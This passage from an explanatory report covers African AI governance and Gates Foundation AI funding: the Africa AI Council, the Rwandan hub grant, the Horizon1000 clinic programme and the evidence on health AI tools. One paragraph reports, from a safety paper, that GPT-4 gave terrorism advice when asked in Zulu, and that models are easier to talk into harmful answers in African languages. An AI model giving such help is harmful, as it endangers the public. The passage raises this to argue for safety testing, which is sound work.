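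The conference took place in November in Conakry, Guinea, not in Kigali. Smart Africa's board formally set up the Council there, according to Biometric Update's *Major AI, DPI initiatives to support Africa single digital market unveiled* (2025). The press release, allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), names the members, whom the organisers chose from more than 400 applicants, but does not include the promised roadmap.

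Seven of the Council's 15 members are ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight are "independent", which seems to mean only that they are not ministers. Four of them work for companies (Google, Microsoft, Orange and the AI firm InstaDeep), and another is Basinga, who gives the Gates Foundation a seat on a body whose creation it publicly supported. Paula Ingabire, the minister who signed the memorandum for the Rwandan hub, is also a member. The foundation can contribute to continental policy through its seat but cannot control it, since Basinga is only one member and the Council's mandate is to make recommendations.

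The Council first met in person in March 2026, alongside a mobile industry trade show in Barcelona. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reports progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships, but does not mention any specific decision or sum of money.

On 1 December 2026 Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an AI Leaders Collective to help the Council's six working groups, which cover infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. Officials, researchers and business people are to work on one narrow question at a time in short "sprints". Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no dates for the first sprints and does not explain how the organisers will choose participants. Although one of the groups covers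 investment, the article does not mention the $60 billion fund.

None of the six groups is specifically for safety. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) had proposed a safety group a month after the summit, to be followed by a permanent regional task force. The paper notes that in African languages, language models make more false claims and are easier to talk into harmful answers. In one recorded case, GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when someone asked in Zulu. GPT-4 is now an old model, but its successors still need to be tested in Zulu, and an African government has more reason to do that than a company in California.

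The three also expected the Council to avoid heavy regulation because of its emphasis on innovation. The governance group could still take up safety. The call for nominations that iAfrica published lists the group's subjects as regulation, standards, policy frameworks and ethics.

Rugege closed the Kigali summit by asking delegates to make sure that "next time we meet, we are reporting on progress". As of early December 2026 there had been no second Global AI Summit on Africa, and no public announcement of one has turned up. The Pan African AI Summit planned for Accra on 22 and 23 September 2026 was a separate event, although Lacina Koné, the head of Smart Africa, was a listed speaker, according to allAfrica's *Smart Africa Chief Lacina Koné to Speak At Pan African Ai Summit* (2026).

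## What the Gates Foundation did after Kigali

The Gates Foundation turned its pledge to Rwanda into a grant within seven months of the summit, while the Africa AI Fund remained a proposal. The foundation then started a clinic programme with OpenAI and promised at least $1 billion for AI.

### The hub in Rwanda

The Gates Foundation's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2025), an entry in its public list of grants, records a grant of $7,374,838 for the Rwandan hub. The grant dates from November 2025 and runs for 34 months, to about September 2028. It is meant to spread AI tools that improve maternal health, farm productivity and learning.

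A month earlier, on 16 October 2025, Rwanda's minister of state for ICT and innovation, Yves Iradukunda, had given senators a much larger figure. He said the foundation's funding had more than doubled to $17.5 million, The New Times reported. The figure is unlikely to be a misprint for $7.5 million, because the newspaper also gave the sum in Rwandan francs.

The two figures probably cover different things. The grant is just under the $7.5 million ceiling in the April memorandum, and its 34-month term is close to the three years agreed then, so it looks like the original pledge, finalised. The other $10 million or so could be grants to other organisations working on the hub's projects, or money the foundation had promised but not yet awarded. Neither the minister's reported remarks nor the grant record explains the difference. The lower figure is safer to use because it is a recorded commitment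 to the institution that runs the hub.

The New Times named five projects:

- Irembo, the company behind Rwanda's online government services, is developing a telemedicine service. Patients would describe their symptoms by phone, text or web chat, and AI would advise them in Kinyarwanda and direct them to care.
- Rwanda Medical Supply, which buys and distributes medicines, would use AI to forecast demand, compare prices and avoid running out of stock.
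- Nurses and midwives with little training would make simple ultrasound sweeps, from which software would estimate the age of the pregnancy and pick out high-risk cases in under ten minutes.
- Smallholder farmers would get advice on crops, pests, soil and markets through WhatsApp, text messages, recorded voice menus or a local agent.
- Primary school teachers would photograph answer sheets in English and mathematics, and software would mark them and identify what each pupil had not understood.

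The plan in April was to spread tools already shown to work, and these five vary widely in how well they fit it. The school project has some track record, because similar systems in India handled 6.23 million assessments in a year. That is good evidence that teachers will use such a tool, but not that their pupils learn more. The medicine forecasts would be the easiest to judge, since a clinic can count the days it goes without malaria drugs. The telemedicine service is the riskiest, because a patient whom the software wrongly reassures may never see a nurse.

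Iradukunda also said that part of the budget would go to local start-ups. The hub is to offer them mentoring and access to computing power, which was not promised in the April press release.

Iradukunda expected the first applications to be running in 2026. In January of that year, Paula Ingabire, the ICT minister, said selection was still under way: "We're picking a few, a handful of use cases". When Bill Gates visited in July, he said Rwanda was working with the foundation and AI companies "to see how it can benefit the health system". Neither Ingabire nor Gates reported a result from the hub.

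### Nigeria, Senegal and Kenya

Nigeria signed its own memorandum with the foundation in June 2025, also for $7.5 million, according to MENA's *Nigeria receives support worth $7.5m from Gates Foundation for AI scaling initiative*. Bosun Tijani, the digital economy minister, said the hub would coordinate the spread of "mature" AI tools. It would bring together government agencies, technology companies, universities and donors, and cover the same three sectors as in Rwanda. Nigeria has more than fifteen times as many people as Rwanda, so the same sum is much smaller per person. It could pay for coordination and some testing, but hardly for a tool in every clinic.

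Senegal's hub opened later. Whitehead (2026), in *Senegal and Gates Foundation Launch AI Scaling Hub in Dakar*, reported the launch on 6 November 2026 and said the hub was meant to move AI from pilot projects into regular use. Senegal was about seven months behind the 12-month plan that CIPESA had reported. The state of the Kenyan hub is unclear.

### Horizon1000

The foundation's main clinic programme, Horizon1000, is separate from the hubs' budgets. The foundation announced it with OpenAI on 21 January 2026, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. The programme aims to work in 1,000 primary care clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda, then expanding to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria. *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* (Jerving, 2026) describes the commitment as up to $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, so some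 of that may be the value of OpenAI's software and staff time. Even if all of it were cash, it would come to at most $50,000 a clinic.

Gates explained the programme by contrasting "vertical" tools, which do one medical job such as reading an ultrasound scan, with "horizontal" ones, which help throughout a patient's care. Horizon1000 concentrates on horizontal tools. In his example, a patient first describes the problem to an AI application, which passes a summary to the doctor. Software then transcribes the consultation, and the patient can ask the application questions afterwards. Gates thinks this could make care up to twice as efficient, mainly by removing paperwork, but the launch coverage cites no study to support that estimate.

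Rwanda also wants help for its more than 60,000 community health workers, who treat people in their villages. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* that about 70% of their cases are malaria, and that Ingabire wants a tool that improves diagnosis and predicts where cases will appear. Malaria is a sensible choice for a trial because a cheap blood test can confirm whether the software was right.

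The first stage covers more than 50 Rwandan clinics. Andrew Muhire, a senior health ministry official, said the technology would strengthen clinical judgment, not replace it, according to Africanews. So clinicians are responsible for checking the advice. Rwanda has about one health worker for every 1,000 people, a quarter of the recommended number, and a nurse with a long queue has little time to question a summary that is worded confidently.

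There may be no check on the software's advice when people use it at home. Gates wants people to have a free "health advisor" in their own language even when they are not at a clinic, but none of the three launch reports describes who would review what it tells them. Zameer Brey's Sudanese example had the same difficulty, but the person relying on the software at home has no medical training. An imperfect adviser could still be better than waiting or asking a neighbour, but somebody would have to measure whether it is.

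Language is a more immediate problem. Audace Niyonkuru, who runs the Rwandan AI company Digital Umuganda, told the Associated Press that tools that do not work in Kinyarwanda would be "a serious barrier to effective care". Developers are working on Kinyarwanda versions.

Rwanda is also an unusually favourable place to start. Ingabire said internet access now reaches about 97% of the population. Across sub-Saharan Africa, fewer than half of health facilities have dependable power, according to the World Economic Forum. Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund, a large funder of work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, warned at Davos that many clinics have no internet connection and some have no electricity. Good results from 50 Rwandan clinics would not show that the same tools can work in a rural Nigerian clinic.

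Sands had an example of a narrower approach: the Global Fund has invested about $170 million over four years in tuberculosis screening with AI. That is more than three times the value of Horizon1000, for a single task. In camps for Sudanese refugees in Chad, which have no radiologists, the software interprets the screening images. Its mistakes are easier to contain than those of a general adviser because a positive screen normally leads to a laboratory test.

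Gates called the $50 million "just the beginning" and expects OpenAI to do more. He said the foundation would probably fund a ranking of AI companies by their generosity, as it already does for drug companies. A ranking might well put useful pressure on the industry, but the foundation would be paying someone to rate its own partners, so whoever compiled the ranking would need to be independent.

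### The $1 billion plan

In September 2026 the foundation announced that it would spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years. allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) gives the approximate division:

| Field | Share | Amount if the total is $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 40% | $400 million |
| Health | 40% | $400 million |
| Agriculture | 10% | $100 million |
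| Data sets and other digital foundations | 10% | $100 million |

The plan's total is far more than anything the foundation promised in Kigali, and the grant for the Rwandan hub is less than 1% of it. But the plan is global. The education share includes tools for American classrooms, and the health share includes drug and vaccine discovery, so the total does not show how much will reach African clinics or schools. allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) puts the foundation's support in 2024 at more than $8 billion, and $500 million a year would be about 6% of that.

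Gates justifies the spending as correcting a market failure, much as Brey had already argued. Mark Suzman, the chief executive, expects the total to grow, but he told Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI*, that AI efficiencies could not make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health. Software can help a nurse decide who needs a drug, but someone still has to buy the drug, which limits the argument that AI suits a time of shrinking budgets.

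On the website, the Gates Foundation's *AI for Equity* also lists a $200 million partnership with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It is not clear whether this counts towards the $1 billion. Ingabire said in January that Rwanda's government was also talking to Anthropic, about a system to analyse health data and help allocate resources.

A week after the $1 billion announcement, the foundation presented a coalition of 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, that will try to make AI work in more languages. Pollard (2026) reported in *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI* that the partners aim to reach more than 3 billion people in five years, largely by coordinating existing efforts. Their joint statement, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* (Gates Foundation), warns that inaccurate translation could lead to misunderstanding and poor decisions.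 It calls for people's consent when collecting data, open access to data that nobody owns, and shared tests that model-makers actually use. The tests may matter most for safety, because a company that never tests its model in Kinyarwanda will not find out how often it gives the wrong dose of a medicine in that language.

At about the same time, some of the largest AI companies were urging their industry to slow development of advanced models. Suzman told Pollard that the language work must still go "full speed ahead." He was not calling for a freeze on AI, but he said the foundation would want to build the language data even if AI stayed at its present level. His position is consistent, since people could still adapt existing models during a pause in training stronger ones. He also thought governments had to regulate AI's effects on cybersecurity and children's development.

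At the same event, Gates said that "we failed to build in the right human values" or ways to keep a moral code in control of what AI systems do. This worry is much broader than the clinical errors and biased data that dominate Brey's interviews. It is also in tension with a plan to put such systems into more clinics and classrooms, although a model that summarises consultations has much less freedom to act than the autonomous agents that worry many researchers.

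In a new statement of the foundation's AI principles, dated 23 October 2026, Suzman begins with who holds power over the technology, and writes that the data, infrastructure and money behind AI are concentrated in a handful of wealthy countries. He concludes from the foundation's 25 years of work that it should listen to communities before choosing a solution, collect data on who is still missing out, and support governments in setting their own priorities. The Rwandan hub fits the last of these aims fairly well, since a national institution runs it and its projects follow government plans for health and farming.

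### How much evidence is enough

The foundation has also funded research into whether the tools work. On 20 February 2026 it joined Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder, in committing $60 million to Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH), a programme of evaluations in poorer countries. The Gates Foundation's announcement, *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026), cites a *Lancet* study that found 86 randomised trials of AI health tools worldwide between 2018 and 2023, only four of them in low- and middle-income countries.

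EVAH's first call covers tools that help frontline workers with triage, diagnosis and referral in sub-Saharan Africa and in South and Southeast Asia. The tools must be past early development, and EVAH favours those trained on representative data and designed for places with few resources. Local teams will help lead the studies, which can include randomised trials, cost analyses and research on whether patients and staff trust the tools. EVAH will publish all the findings openly.

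Brey made his only known public remarks since the Kigali summit on the same day, at the World Health Organization roundtable. EVAH is meant to answer the questions he said funders had neglected. According to his Gates Foundation profile, his job also includes building up evidence on AI. But the foundation launched Horizon1000 a month before EVAH invited its first proposals, and a trial that measures health can take years, so governments may have to decide whether to expand the clinic programme before the results are in.

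By the time of the summit, PATH and its partners had begun what the World Economic Forum described as one of the largest real-world randomised trials of AI in African primary care. They built a large language model into the electronic patient records of working clinics in Kenya, where it assists clinicians during consultations. Because the trial assigns the tool at random, a difference in results is unlikely to come from better clinicians or healthier patients. The researchers set out to measure both quality of care and patient outcomes, which makes the trial a test of the highest of Brey's four levels of evaluation.

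In July 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a primary care provider, published some of the most widely reported findings so far, from a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. A tool called AI Consult reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. If these are relative reductions, as such figures usually are, and clinicians had been misdiagnosing ten patients in every hundred, the tool would have prevented one or two of those errors. This is a worthwhile gain for software, and it comes from real consultations. But many errors do no lasting harm, so the figures do not show how many more patients recovered. Both organisations also had an interest in a good result.

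Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* uses the Penda study to argue that announcements are getting ahead of the evidence. The article accepts that AI could help close the gap between what patients need and what clinics provide, but objects to "premature celebration", which it treats as more dangerous than failure. This concern has some merit, because a failed pilot costs a funder some money, while a ministry that believes a tool is already proven may stop checking it or cut the staff who would have noticed its mistakes.

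The foundation's own publicity is open to the same criticism. Its overview of its AI work mentions "meaningful boosts" in farmers' yields and incomes from AI advice but does not give the size of the gains.

Gates made the opposite case in a speech at the University of Global Health Equity in Rwanda on 22 July 2026. He argued that if events take their normal course, AI will benefit a narrow part of the world, because the profits and data centres are in rich countries. He said that "if anything, we should bring AI to those in need" first, since Africa has the most overloaded health workers (Gates 2026, *Paul E. Farmer Butaro Dialogues on Health Equity and Innovation*). allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026) reported the speech as a warning that introducing AI late would deepen health inequalities.

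Delay does harm, and people who call for more evidence sometimes forget this. Nearly 5 million children die before the age of five every year, and more than 300,000 women die from complications of pregnancy and childbirth. But in his speech, Gates credits the fall in child deaths since 2000 to better health systems and to vaccines against pneumonia, diarrhoea and other diseases. AI has to compete with these for money, and their effect on deaths is far better established, which is a reason to choose carefully what to fund.

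Gates said institutions like the university would still have to test whether the tools handle local languages well enough and cover the right illnesses. Bilal Mateen, PATH's AI chief, argues in *When developing AI for health, scale needs rails* that the future of African health AI depends as much on "boring infrastructure" as on bold capital.

The clinic programme, Horizon1000, could satisfy both sides better than it seems to now. It cannot start in 1,000 clinics at once, so some will have to wait anyway. If its managers chose the order at random, they could compare the clinics that already had the tools with those still waiting, without delaying the rollout. The launch reports do not mention such a comparison.
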